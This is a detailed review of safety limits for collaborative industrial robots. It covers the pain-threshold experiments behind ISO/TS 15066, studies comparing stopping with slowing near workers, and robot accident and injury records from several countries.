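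Zanella and colleagues calculated speed limits for the Panda under different assumptions. The average limit is 1.55 metres per second if the arm is known to be able to hit only a chest that is free to recoil, and the controller uses the arm's effective mass in each posture. The limit falls to 0.15 metres per second if the controller has to allow for the face and uses the mass shortcut, and to 0.10 if there is also a risk of trapping. So about nine tenths of the permitted speed depends on information about the person and her surroundings, which has to come from the robot's sensors or the layout of the workspace. Raising the speed based on this information is safe only while the information is correct, because if a face is misidentified as a chest, the arm will hit the face at a speed calculated for the chest.

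## Experiments on what contact people can tolerate

Every permitted speed under power and force limiting (PFL) is calculated from a figure for the force or pressure a person can tolerate. The pressure figures in ISO/TS 15066 come from a single laboratory study at the University of Mainz, and the force figures from a search of older literature.

### The Mainz study

DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* describes a study, finished in 2014, that tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66 at 29 points on the body. Of these adults, 57 were men and 40 were metal workers. Each volunteer sat or stood in a frame while vacuum mattresses kept the body still, as DGUV's *Pain threshold map* describes. A machine called an algometer then pushed a small probe against the chosen point with steadily rising force. DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)*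 (2015) explains that the volunteers pressed a button when the pressure became painful, which marked their pain threshold.

Pain thresholds varied widely between people. At the chewing muscle in the cheek, half the volunteers felt pain by 15 newtons, with the 10th percentile at 9 newtons and the 90th at 26. At the tip of the forefinger, the median was 58 newtons, with the 10th percentile at 35 and the 90th at 102. Men and metal workers tolerated more force than the others, while age made little difference.

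A film on the probe recorded how pressure varied across its 14 by 14 millimetre face. At the fingertip, a force of 58 newtons averages about 30 newtons per square centimetre (N/cm²) over that face, but the median peak pressure was 185 N/cm². Most of the load evidently fell on small areas, such as the probe's edges.

Across 12,047 measurements, ten people got a total of 16 small bruises. The researchers concluded that the onset of pain is a safe limit for clamping forces on healthy people at the points they tested, but warned that the results do not readily apply to sick people.

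### From 100 thresholds to one limit

DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) explains that the standards committee set the limit at each point on the body to the third quartile of the 100 volunteers' pain thresholds. This means that about three quarters of the volunteers had begun to feel pain by the time the pressure reached the limit. The limit for the cheek is 110 N/cm², but half the volunteers felt pain there by 66 N/cm², and the most sensitive tenth by 34 N/cm².

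A contact that meets the pressure limit will therefore probably hurt slightly. This fits poorly with the specification's stated aim, which *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, a later paper on volunteer tests, describes as allowing no stress beyond the onset of pain.

DGUV's own research institute, the IFA, derived the force limits from 180 published sources. These limits refer to injuries below grade 1 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a scale from road safety on which grade 1 is a minor injury. The specification therefore bases its pressure limits on pain and its force limits on slight injury. The table gives both kinds of limit for three of the 29 points.

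| Point on the body | Peak pressure, quasi-static contact | Force, quasi-static contact | Force, transient contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back of the non-dominant hand | 190 N/cm² | 140 N | 280 N |
| Breastbone | 120 N/cm² | 140 N | 280 N |
| Chewing muscle (face) | 110 N/cm² | 65 N | No value |

The last column did not come from impact tests either. The Mainz algometer only squeezed, so the study could not show what people tolerate in a blow lasting a fraction of a second. The committee instead doubled the quasi-static limits for both pressure and force everywhere except the head and face. DGUV cites two earlier publications for this multiplier and says the literature gives values of at least two and usually more.

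### Testing the multiplier with a pendulum

Researchers at Fraunhofer IFF, an applied research institute in Magdeburg, later tested impacts directly. *Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019) reports three studies that ran from 2015 to 2019. They involved 112 volunteers in total and produced about 29,000 results.

The team hung a weight of roughly 6 or 16 kilograms from two parallel bars and let it swing against the volunteer. Each swing was 0.05 metres per second faster than the one before, or 0.01 for the head. The series ended when the volunteer said "stop" or the pendulum reached its top speed of 1.25 metres per second. The researchers estimated the pain threshold as the midpoint between the last painless blow and the first painful one. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so that they could not tense their muscles in time. For blunt contact, a foam disc 30 millimetres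 across struck the skin.

They tested 28 of the 29 points. The doctors ruled out the neck muscle because nerves that control vital functions run close to it, and a blow might make the volunteer lose consciousness.

The next table compares the resulting force limits, again at the third quartile, with those in the specification. The first figure in each pair is for quasi-static contact and the second for transient contact.

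| Point on the body | Specification | Fraunhofer tests | Measured multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forefinger joint, dominant hand | 140 / 280 N | 160 / 450 N | 2.8 |
| Back of the non-dominant hand | 140 / 280 N | 140 / 250 N | 1.8 |
| Breastbone | 140 / 280 N | 90 / 110 N | 1.2 |
| Shoulder joint | 210 / 420 N | 70 / 110 N | 1.6 |
| Chewing muscle (face) | 65 N / no value | 50 / 70 N | 1.4 |

The measured multiplier for force averages a little under two across all the tested points, so the committee's guess of two was good as an average but less good for particular parts of the body. The measured values range from 1.1 at the temple to 2.8 at the forefinger joint, and are below two at 14 of the 25 tested points where the specification doubles the limit. Doubling is more cautious for pressure, because the measured multiplier was at least two at most points.

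The absolute values matter more than the ratio. The specification's force limits are close to or below the measured pain thresholds for the hand, but far above them for the trunk. The specification allows a robot to strike a worker's breastbone with 280 newtons, although three quarters of the volunteers felt pain by about 110 newtons. The force limits refer to injury, which helps explain the gap, but an integrator who reads the whole table as a list of pain thresholds will expect much gentler contact than the force limits ensure.

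The pendulum tests also have weaknesses. Straps and cushions held the struck body part in place, but the limit for transient contact is meant for a part that can recoil. *A Statistical Model* argues that the results are still comparable because the pendulum itself could bounce back. It also cautions that pain thresholds vary within small areas of skin, so a limit measured at one point may not hold for the surrounding region.

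### A dispute about the pressure limits

Eleven of the Fraunhofer volunteers repeated the Mainz test with the same type of algometer and probe. They felt pain at forces similar to those in Mainz, but the recorded peak pressures were much lower. The third-quartile pressure for the non-dominant palm was 70 N/cm², compared with 260 N/cm² in Mainz, and for the cheek it was 30 N/cm², compared with 110 N/cm².

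The forces agreed, so greater sensitivity cannot explain much of this difference. A likelier cause is how each team measured or processed the pressure. The film does not cover the corners of the probe, and both teams estimated the missing values. According to *A Statistical Model*, the Fraunhofer team began a computer simulation to check those estimates but had no budget to finish it. The paper also finds that the same numbers appear as 90th percentiles in one report and as 80th percentiles in a later article on the Mainz data.

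Two further pieces of evidence support the lower values. A South Korean study of 90 men, using the same kind of setup, got results much closer to Fraunhofer's. And if the Mainz values for squeezing were right, people would tolerate less pressure in a brief blow than in a slow squeeze at 18 of the 28 tested points, even though they tolerated more force in a blow at all 28. Behrens and Pliske strongly recommended the lower values for future standards. Eleven people are a small group compared with 100, but the committee had years to order a larger comparison, and Zanella and colleagues report that the 2025 edition kept the 2016 limits unchanged.

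### Pain or injury as the criterion

The reasons for basing limits on pain are mostly practical. Researchers can measure the onset of pain at nearly every point on a living person's body without harming them. They cannot ethically break volunteers' bones to find the threshold for fractures, and even bruising someone's face is hard to justify. Pain also usually begins well before damage. *A Statistical Model* cites early volunteer studies in which bruising or swelling began at roughly three times the load that first caused pain.

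That margin is also the main argument against basing limits on pain. Tripling the force limit would let the 9.5-kilogram robot in the earlier example move at about 0.5 metres per second, instead of 0.17, where it could trap a hand. *A Statistical Model* predicts that limits based on pain will produce slow robots and calls for discussion of whether future standards should allow slight injury instead.

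Pain thresholds are also subjective, and nobody in the Fraunhofer tests could check whether a volunteer had stopped too early or too late. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* reports pressures at the onset of pain that ranged from 6 to 127 N/cm² at a single point on the body. A possible middle course, reflected in the paper's title, is to measure how much pain people can bear as well as when it starts. Limits also depend on whose pain they represent, because men had higher thresholds than women at many points on the body. The Fraunhofer team therefore had to choose a mix, and calculated its limits for a workforce that is 70 per cent male.

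Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, object that pain thresholds do not reflect how badly a contact could injure someone, which a risk assessment has to establish. They prefer to describe the danger using properties of the robot that an engineer can control directly. One author, Sami Haddadin, has long worked on building injury data into robot controllers. He also held shares in Franka Emika, whose robot the paper tests, which the paper declares as a potential conflict of interest. Any maker of such robots would benefit from higher speed limits.

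Most injury data come from accidents far more violent than a bump from a collaborative robot. *A Statistical Model* rejects data from cadavers and animals because the loads in those experiments are typically fatal. Zimmermann, Huelke and Clermont (2022), in *Experimental Comparison of Biofidel Measuring Devices*, summarise work from 2011 in which Haddadin found car makers' crash-injury scales often unsuitable for workplaces and called for a new scale of minor injuries. Pig skin offers a partial substitute. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* describes experiments in which researchers struck pig tissue to find which combinations of robot mass, speed and shape would injure it, then used the results to control a robot.

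For ordinary contact with a hand or forearm, pain is the better-supported criterion today, because it has been measured in tests that injured almost no one. It is a weaker guide where contact can be dangerous without being painful. A blow to the neck might make somebody faint, and a padded robot arm can push without hurting the skin and still overload the tissue underneath or knock a worker over. This is why DGUV wants a force limit alongside the pressure limit.

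### Different verdicts on the same robot

To test whether a robot meets whichever criterion applies, the integrator drives it against an instrument that imitates the body with a rubber pad, a spring and a force sensor. DGUV specifies a spring stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre for a hand or face and 25 for the chest.

Zimmermann and two colleagues at the IFA compared three such instruments from different manufacturers by striking each one with a motor-driven rod and a pendulum. The peak forces differed by 5 per cent on average, and DGUV gives 5 to 10 per cent as typical. At a limit of 140 newtons, that is 7 to 14 newtons, which can decide whether a robot operating close to the limit passes but is otherwise tolerable. The specification gives little guidance on how to set up the measurement. Computer & Automation's *Human-robot collaboration / cobots* reports that Fraunhofer researchers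 and international experts have since written a separate ISO document, ISO/PAS 5672, to standardise the measurement.

How the integrator mounts the instrument has a much larger effect. DGUV has integrators fix it in place, even when testing a blow in free space, so that the results are repeatable. A fixed instrument cannot recoil as a hand would, so for the 9.5-kilogram robot the measured force is about four times too high. The practice is cautious, but it can fail a robot whose contact with a free hand would be well within the limit.

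The wording of the specification can also change whether a contact is judged acceptable. Kirschner and colleagues show that it defines transient contact in two ways, first by whether the body part can recoil and later also by how briefly the contact lasts. These definitions conflict when a robot arm traps a hand against a table, detects the collision and backs away at once, because the hand could not recoil but the contact was brief. A white paper published by TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, distinguishes transient from quasi-static contact mainly by whether it lasts longer than half a second.

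Kirschner and colleagues calculated the permitted speed for four commercial robots under competing interpretations of the standard. The UR10e may approach at 1.25 metres per second if the integrator treats a trapped hand as free to move because the contact is short, but at only 0.28 metres per second if the calculation accounts for the trapping.

The team then measured the robots' contact forces with an instrument that could take at most 500 newtons. They did not test the faster speeds on the hand setting because they expected forces above that. At the slower speeds, the calculated force was about 280 newtons, but three of the four robots clearly exceeded it at the position nearer their base. The Techman TM5 reached 427 newtons there and 292 further out. So for a trapped hand, the stricter reading is much safer than the lenient one but does not guarantee compliance.

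The paper also reports that the formula greatly overestimates the force on a person's back. That result is doubtful. For the Franka Emika robot, the paper's stated values give a speed of about 0.95 metres per second under the stricter reading, but its table lists 0.40, and a slower test produces less force.

Kirschner and colleagues conclude that integrators should measure instead of calculating. Finding a safe speed for one contact position and one body part took them about 50 minutes, and they estimate that three positions and two body parts would take more than five hours. The integrator has to repeat the work whenever the installation changes. DGUV adds that the forces may drift even without deliberate changes, as joints and brakes wear or after a crash, and advises yearly inspections.

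### When a stopped arm keeps pressing

A robot arm may stay in contact with a person after a protective stop. According to the Fraunhofer team, the force in a pinching contact stays constant once the robot has stopped. The brakes hold the arm in place, and the compressed tissue keeps pushing back against it.

Under the specification's figures, this can turn an acceptable contact into a breach. Suppose an arm traps a hand against a table and reaches a force of 200 newtons before it halts. If the hand has a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, the arm has compressed it by about 2.7 millimetres. The contact complies for the first half second, but then the limit falls to 140 newtons while the halted arm is still pressing with 200. The arm has to back away by 0.8 millimetres to comply again, and by 2.7 millimetres to free the hand.

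Duration also affects the kind of injury. According to Kirschner and colleagues, a sharp edge that briefly strikes a trapped body part may only graze it, but is likely to cut or pierce it if the pressure continues.

Kirschner and colleagues note that almost all collaborative robots now back away automatically after a collision. This frees a hand pinned between the robot's arm and a table, if the robot detects the contact and has room to retreat. It would not free fingers caught in a closed gripper, because the arm would drag them along.

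DGUV therefore requires that a trapped person always have a way to get free, and gives the example of a switch that releases the robot arm's mechanical brakes. It also wants the design to prevent clamping where possible and otherwise to confine it to the person's arms and hands. When the brakes are released, the robot arm may sag and press harder on a hand beneath it, so the integrator has to know which way each joint will move. The worker must also be able to reach the switch with her free hand.

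The volunteers in the pinching tests could release themselves. At Fraunhofer, they held a switch throughout, and the rod sprang back at once when they pressed it fully. The thresholds were therefore measured under pressure that a person could end as soon as it began to hurt. But the limits for quasi-static contact apply for as long as a robot arm keeps pressing, even when the person cannot make it stop.

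## Experiments comparing stopping with slowing down

A robot that stops whenever someone comes near loses time for as long as that person stays, plus the time it takes to restart. A robot that always moves slowly enough for contact to be safe loses time on every movement, even when nobody is nearby. Which robot gets more done depends mainly on how much of the day people spend close to it.

### When halting is faster

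According to *Combining Speed and Separation Monitoring with Power and Force Limiting* (Lucci, Lacevic and colleagues, 2020), the UR5, a small collaborative arm, can move at 1 metre per second but meets the PFL limits only below 0.25 metres per second. If its task consists entirely of travel, the arm covers 900 metres in an hour at 0.25 metres per second. Behind a fence or under SSM, it can run at full speed while nobody is near and cover the same distance in 15 minutes. Halting when people are near is therefore faster than always moving slowly, unless they are near for more than 45 minutes of the hour.

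Gripping and screwing take the same time at either speed. If they make up half the full-speed cycle, the break-even point falls to 36 minutes, and the time lost in restarting lowers it further. Lucci and colleagues similarly recommend SSM for occasional visits and PFL where the operator spends long periods in the workspace, because SSM would keep the arm still or nearly still during those periods.

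Walter, Bexten and colleagues (2022), in *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing*, compare three layouts for fastening large aircraft parts, but give no timings: a fence, a fixed robot behind light curtains, and a mobile robot with a safety zone that moves with it. The fence makes it cumbersome to move the parts in and out. With the mobile robot, a worker follows behind and finishes the fasteners that the arm cannot reach, so a smaller gap lets the two do more work at once and makes accidental stops less likely. They prefer speed and separation monitoring to power and force limiting for this robot because monitoring also protects people from the hazards of the tool.

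### Adding a contact limit to a distance limit

A robot arm can also follow both rules, as in the 2019 method where it brakes only to a tolerable contact speed. Lucci and colleagues combine the rules by adding the two permitted speeds together. In their example, an arm with an effective mass of 14 kilograms might trap somebody's upper arm, which gives a PFL limit of about 0.23 metres per second. The robot needs half a second to stop, so at a gap of 20 centimetres their simplified form of SSM permits 0.40 metres per second, the gap divided by the stopping time. The combined rule therefore permits 0.63 metres per second. Their version of SSM assumes that people are standing still or moving slowly, so it leaves out their walking speed. In the earlier example, walking speed accounted for more than half of the 1.19-metre distance.

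The experiment compared the three rules on a two-armed ABB YuMi robot facing an operator, while both made repetitive movements in a shared space. A camera tracked the operator, and the robot adjusted its speed accordingly. On average, the arm approached the operator 20 per cent faster under the combined rule than under SSM, and 460 per cent faster than under PFL.

The PFL baseline is weak because the YuMi already meets the PFL limits at full speed. The researchers cut those limits to a tenth of their normal values so that PFL would slow the robot.

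The comparison with SSM is fairer, but the combined rule always permits a higher speed, so it was certain to do better and the experiment could only measure by how much. The researchers did not measure how long a task took. They counted only moments when the arm was moving towards the operator from less than 40 centimetres away. Conditions in the three runs were similar but not identical.

Lucci and colleagues' main measure was approach speed divided by distance, which averaged 0.64 per second under SSM and 1.18 under the combined rule. At the higher value, an arm 20 centimetres from the operator approaches at 24 centimetres per second and would arrive in less than a second. They treat a high value as a sign of productivity, but a high value also leaves less time to react if the camera loses track of the operator.

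### Carrying on after a touch

Robots that allow contact still lose time if they stop at every touch, which *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* describes as the usual setting in industry. The researchers compared this setting with a rule that stops the arm only when the estimated contact force exceeds the limit. They covered a UR10e arm in touch-sensitive skin and had it imitate a pick-and-place task, during which it hit three hanging buckets and a force gauge fixed to a table. No people took part, so the buckets, which weighed 5.6 kilograms each, stood in for human arms and the gauge for a trapped hand. Each stop lasted at least a second. The table of results gives average task times over ten runs on the real robot.

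| Arm speed | Stop at every touch | Stop only above the force limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | 21 s | 6.3 s |
| 0.6 m/s | 14.5 s | 8 s |

Under the force rule, the arm finished this task sooner at 0.4 metres per second than at 0.6. It stopped about once per run at the lower speed, evidently at the gauge, and about four times at the higher speed.

Using buckets exaggerates the benefit of slowing down, because they swung back and hit the robot arm again, and each new touch could trigger another stop. A worker would normally pull her arm away. But a one-second pause is short for a factory, where somebody may have to restart the robot by hand.

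Both speeds are also well above the standard formula's limits for this robot. The researchers consider the formula far too cautious, and the gauge readings averaged less than the 140 newtons allowed for a trapped hand. But the foam they had laid on the gauge lowered the readings by about a fifth. They estimate the true average at 117 newtons, with a spread of 53 either way, so some impacts probably exceeded the limit.

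### Predicting movement and changing the path

Two other experiments compare one form of continuous limiting with another, because their baseline already slows the arm gradually and stops it only when someone is very close.

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) starts from a standard speed and separation monitoring (SSM) module, which assumes that the person is walking towards the robot at a constant 1.6 metres per second. With the paper's settings, the arm must not move towards a person who is within 0.49 metres, and may approach at 1 metre per second only when she is at least about 1.5 metres away. By contrast, *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* describes systems that track a person's position continuously and let the robot keep working with her about 0.2 metres away.

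The new controllers measure the person's speed and acceleration and predict how small the gap between person and robot would become if the robot had to brake. Both are safety filters, which check each proposed movement and change it as little as possible to stay within the limit. One lets the robot leave the planned path freely, while the other slows it down along the path and lets it stray only a set amount. The researchers ran each controller for 15,000 seconds on a simulated UR10e doing a pick-and-place task, using recordings of human movement.

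| Controller | Laps completed | Points on the path reached | Average speed, as a share of the planned speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SSM module | 41 | 100% | 15% |
| Filter that may leave the path | 994 | 63% | Not given |
| Filter that stays near the path | 789 | 93% | 81% |

The filter with the most laps missed more than a third of its points, and an arm that misses a pick-up point has not done its job. The other filter gave a more useful result, completing about 19 times as many laps as the standard module. That ratio is hard to reconcile with the speeds in the same table, which differ by a factor of only about five. At 15 per cent of the planned speed, the standard module should have completed nearly 150 laps.

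The comparison also changes two things at once, because the filters can use measured movement and leave the path, while the standard module can do neither. The simulation used recordings of people, who could not step aside or lean in as the arm moved, so it cannot show how a worker would react. The paper's headline figure, a 63 per cent reduction in path error, compares the two new filters, so it does not show whether slowing is better than stopping.

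Parma and colleagues report path errors but no lap counts for a real UR10e with live tracking of a person. The arm sometimes kept moving towards the person when the calculated separation was already below the minimum, because it could not reverse quickly enough. This does not fit the paper's conclusion that the method "mathematically guarantees safety". The researchers suggest a larger margin, which would presumably reduce the number of extra laps.

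In *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications*, Tonola, Faroni and colleagues (2025) also used a UR10e, which had to reach a target over a table while an operator worked there. Their program recalculates the path up to five times a second and chooses the one with the shortest predicted time, counting the slowdowns the safety module would impose near the operator. They ran 50 simulations with a mannequin and 20 trials in a real cell for each condition.

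In the simulations, the program cut the time to reach the target by about 60 per cent when the mannequin stayed for 20 seconds. The baseline kept the arm stopped for as long as the mannequin was nearby, so the gain depended partly on the length of visit the researchers chose. A program that looked for the shortest free path, without allowing for slowdowns, did about as badly as the baseline because it kept moving the arm close to the mannequin.

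The advantage shrank in the real cell, where the researchers held the robot to 30 per cent of its top speed for safety. The operator had often left before the arm reached the altered part of its path. In further simulations with 16 combinations of safety settings, the advantage disappeared under the most cautious ones, because no path was far enough from the mannequin to avoid a slowdown. Tonola and colleagues say that the safety module alone is often adequate when people's visits are brief and rare.

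Walter and colleagues argue that any robot that steers around people must still be able to halt quickly, in case the equipment fails during the manoeuvre. It therefore needs as much separation as a robot that simply stops. Parma and colleagues' controllers follow this principle in one respect. When the one that stays near the path can't find a permitted movement, it brakes as hard as possible until the arm stops.

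### Results from two production cells

The best evidence from working factories concerns where the robot stops. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) studied two production cells at two companies. In each cell, a laser scanner monitored an outer and an inner field. The robot slowed steadily as a person approached through the outer field and stopped when the person entered the inner one.

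The most productive size for the inner field depends on how many people walk past, which the integrator does not know when setting up the cell. A large field allows a high speed, but people walking past keep triggering stops. They rarely trigger stops with a small field, but the robot has to move more slowly or brake harder to stop within the shorter distance. Hard braking strains heavy robots and their loads, so for these robots a smaller field usually means a lower speed.

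The researchers therefore recorded where people walked over several shifts. They replayed the recordings against each possible field, counted the stops it would have caused, and added the time lost in those stops to the time lost by moving more slowly. From these totals, they proposed a safety distance of 1.435 metres instead of 1.744 for the cell they describe in detail. A safety engineer had to review the proposal, and the camera had no control over the robot, so a tracking error could make the advice worse but not disable the existing protection.

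Productivity rose by 9 per cent on average across the two cells. Bajrami and colleagues call their figures indicative, and confidentiality agreements kept them from publishing the full data. They contrast the gain with laboratory work by Scalera and colleagues (2022), who resized the safety zones continuously while the robot moved. Scalera's team cut total task time by up to 60.8 per cent compared with fixed zones, and by up to 26.5 per cent compared with another method that adjusted the zones. The laboratory system had near-perfect information about the person's position and could control the robot directly, so the smaller factory gain is unsurprising.

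Despite a measured gain, the team found no test customers beyond the first two, partly because of worries about data protection. The participating companies were also reluctant to change a safety arrangement that had already passed its acceptance test, since any change requires a new risk assessment. The paper cites a survey of German integrators in which 75 per cent said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve, but only 32 per cent thought it worthwhile to use new data to reassess a cell already in operation. Werner Kraus is an author of both the survey and the paper.

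### How people respond

Slow robots also make workers wait. *Socially interactive industrial robots* describes a task in which a person and a robot each assemble half of a product and then join the halves together. At the highest speed that EU safety rules allow, the robot takes about 50 seconds to assemble its half and the person takes about 25, so the person waits about 25 seconds in every cycle. A fence would not help, because they do the last step together. The researchers expected the waiting to cause boredom and frustration. They also prepared a shorter task for the robot, because they thought a robot that finished first might stress workers.

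In *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration*, Lasota and Shah (2015) had participants do a shared task with a robot that planned its movements around them, and with one that always took the shortest path. With the adaptive robot, people finished 5.57 per cent faster and kept 15.1 per cent more distance. The robot's idle time fell by 17.3 per cent, but the participants' idle time fell by only 2.96 per cent. Participants also reported feeling safer and more comfortable. However, shortest-path movement is an easy baseline to beat because it doesn't account for the person.

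A later user study, in *Learning and planning for optimal synergistic human-robot coordination in manufacturing contexts* (2025), found no such difference in how safe people felt. Participants worked with four methods of dividing and ordering tasks, all running on the same safety module, and typically said they felt safe with each one. They did notice differences in how close the robot came, how often it was interrupted and how smoothly the work went, and their overall satisfaction differed too. The researchers suggest that the safety module made people feel safe regardless of the planning method. If they are right, frequent interruptions make a robot less pleasant to work with but don't make it seem more dangerous.

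Neither experiment had people work with both a robot that slows and one that halts. *Optimizing Human–Robot Teaming Performance through Q-Learning-Based Task Load Adjustment* comes closer. Participants measured parts that a robot brought them while wristbands recorded their physiological data. The robot either moved at 225 millimetres per second throughout or slowed to a third of that speed when it detected the participant. This design can show how slowing affects people's work and stress, but it has no halting condition.

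How well a robot communicates may affect how much time people lose to stops. *Collaborative Conversation in Safe Multimodal Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) compared standard communication with a system that predicted blockages and slowdowns and talked to the person to avoid them. Average task time fell from 196 to 150 seconds, and the robot's downtime fell from 70 to 35 seconds. The experiment tested prediction and communication together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

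## Accident records and workplace studies

Published injury counts from the United States, South Korea and Germany cannot show whether continuous speed and force limits have made work near robots safer than fences and stops did. That comparison requires separate injury counts for collaborative applications and fenced robots, each divided by the hours people spent near the robots. Only one of the published counts tries to separate collaborative work from the rest, its coding is unreliable, and none includes hours of exposure.

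Counting hours of exposure could change the answer. Suppose a technician spends 10 hours a year inside a fenced cell, while a packer spends 1,500 hours a year beside a force-limited arm. If both kinds of robot injure one person a year for every 1,000 robots, they look equally safe, but the fenced robot is 150 times as dangerous per hour of exposure.

The records are still useful for showing how people get hurt, and so which injuries a limit or a stop might have prevented.

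### Deaths at robots that started moving again

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths in 26 years. Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), searched a national census of workplace deaths for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read the description of each case to confirm it. The robot was fixed in place in 34 of the 41 deaths. In 32 of the 41, it hit or caught the person while moving under its own power. Most of the robots appeared to be traditional industrial ones, so the study is mainly evidence about machines that normally work behind a fence.

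At least 24 cases occurred during maintenance. The descriptions of 17 of these include the task. In 12 of those 17, it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault, which are jobs that take a worker inside the fence.

Layne also describes three deaths that state investigators examined. In one, a light sensor was tripped by accident and a robotic platform struck the worker. Another worker had climbed onto the robot of an injection-moulding machine to look for tools when the machine began its next cycle. The third was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated and crushed the worker. In all three cases the machine still had power and nobody had locked it out, that is, secured the power supply in the off position so that no one could restart the machine.

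A robot waiting for its next signal looks the same as one that is switched off, and an ordinary pause, unlike a monitored standstill, has no check for movement. The three deaths therefore support making halts more reliable. For traditional robots, Layne likewise recommends keeping people out of the guarded area, and cutting and locking out the power for non-routine work. A force limit might protect someone from a light arm that restarts, but it seems unlikely to help someone under a forklift.

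Even the number of deaths is uncertain. ISHN's *OSHA in the age of robotics*, an article in a safety trade magazine, cites an earlier NIOSH count of 61 deaths from the same census between 1992 and 2015. Layne's total is a third lower although it covers two more years. He kept only the cases he could confirm, which may explain part of the difference. The census has no separate code for robots, so he searched by keyword, and he thinks he missed some deaths. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* reports that investigators in Washington State also have to search by keyword and says a standard classification would help.

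### Trapped hands and struck heads

Injury records cover more cases than death records. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) covers 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea from 2009 to 2019. It uses government statistics and investigation reports, and sorts the accidents by type, task and injured body part.

A machine caught or crushed part of the body in 191 cases (52 per cent), and 134 cases (36 per cent) were collisions. Hands and fingers accounted for 31 per cent of the injuries, the head and face for 24 per cent, and the neck, shoulders and chest for 22 per cent.

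These categories do not show how many of the robots were in collaborative applications. If accidents in those applications follow the same pattern, trapping would be the most common kind, and the head and face would be among the parts injured most often. Published methods of calculating a safe speed for trapping disagree by a factor of four, and ISO gives no permitted force for a brief impact to the head or face.

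Of the accidents, 46 per cent happened while the robot was in operation and 43 per cent during maintenance. The operating accidents typically began with something abnormal. For example, a worker reached in to remove a foreign object without properly stopping the robot, or the robot moved suddenly while somebody was dealing with an emergency. Stopping the robot first might have prevented the first kind of accident, but that depended on the worker choosing to do it.

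Lee and colleagues classify unsafe behaviour, such as entering a dangerous place, as the direct cause of 237 of the 369 accidents. Whether an action counts as unsafe depends on the type of safeguard. With speed and separation monitoring (SSM), a person walking up to the robot is an ordinary event that the system has to handle.

The most serious US injuries show a similar pattern. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in severe injury reports to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents, which led to 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which led to 27 injuries, mainly fractures to the legs and feet.

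The researchers call for guards and for collision avoidance systems that can detect individual extremities. Such detection would be difficult in many SSM installations. The laser scanners in the NIST testbed, for instance, swept a plane about 40 centimetres above the floor, where they could detect a leg but not a hand reaching over a table. The reports cover only severe injuries, so they cannot show how often a force-limited arm bruises somebody.

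### The Ohio claims

*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these studies that tries to identify collaborative work. A keyword search of the state's insurance records for injured workers produced 2,399 possible cases. Three reviewers read each one and agreed on 1,076. Most were minor, with 85 per cent involving no more than seven days off work. The reviewers then coded the robot and its surroundings.

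| Feature | Yes | No | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative | 815 (75.7%) | 34 (3.2%) | 227 (21.1%) |
| In a cage | 150 (13.9%) | 336 (31.2%) | 590 (54.8%) |
| Powered at the time | 522 (48.5%) | 202 (18.8%) | 352 (32.7%) |

The coding behind the first row is too loose to establish that three quarters of the injuries happened in collaborative applications. The reviewers worked from descriptions of one to three sentences, and their examples of collaborative applications were assembly, material handling, inspection and welding, all of which fenced robots also do. They coded 815 claims as collaborative but only 336 as involving a robot without a cage, so in at least 479 of the collaborative claims the robot was in a cage or its surroundings were unknown.

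Another problem is that the claims begin ten years before ISO's 2011 edition set out the four methods of collaboration. Claims became less frequent over time, so probably more than half predate that edition. The code seems to mean that somebody was working with a robot, but it does not show whether a safety system was limiting the robot's speed or force.

The claims are more informative about injuries that neither a limit nor a stop would have prevented. Overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts, accounts for 222 claims, and falls, slips and trips account for another 114, which together is almost a third of the total. A further 165 people were hurt by striking against an object or piece of equipment, which need not have been moving. In one case, a worker reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch, and the wheel ran over his hand.

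Robot-related claims fell by 51 per cent over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that the robot safety standards published in this period may have contributed. The timing is consistent with this, but they could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers. In manufacturing, claims fell from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting factory work. The data also leave out most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves. Better machines, fewer workers and changes in reporting could all have contributed to the fall.

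### Accidents per robot in Germany

The German figure is closer to an accident rate, but it is measured per robot. *Improvements in robot application safety*, a post by Universal Robots, which manufactures collaborative arms, gives 4.3 accidents per 10,000 industrial robots in 2020. It reports that the rate has improved by 6 to 7 per cent a year and concludes that industrial robots have been getting steadily safer.

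The figure combines all industrial robots, so it cannot show how collaborative applications compare with fenced ones. If a tenth of the robots were in collaborative applications, an overall rate of 4.3 per 10,000 could mean 3.9 for fenced robots and 7.8 for collaborative ones, which would make collaborative applications twice as dangerous. It could also mean 4.5 for fenced robots and 2.3 for collaborative ones, which would make them about half as dangerous. A robot that runs all year behind a fence with nobody near it also lowers the average, for reasons unrelated to contact limits.

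Universal Robots compares its figure with a US estimate that a forklift has an 8 per cent risk of an accident each year, 186 times as high. The two numbers come from different countries and are probably based on different definitions of an accident.

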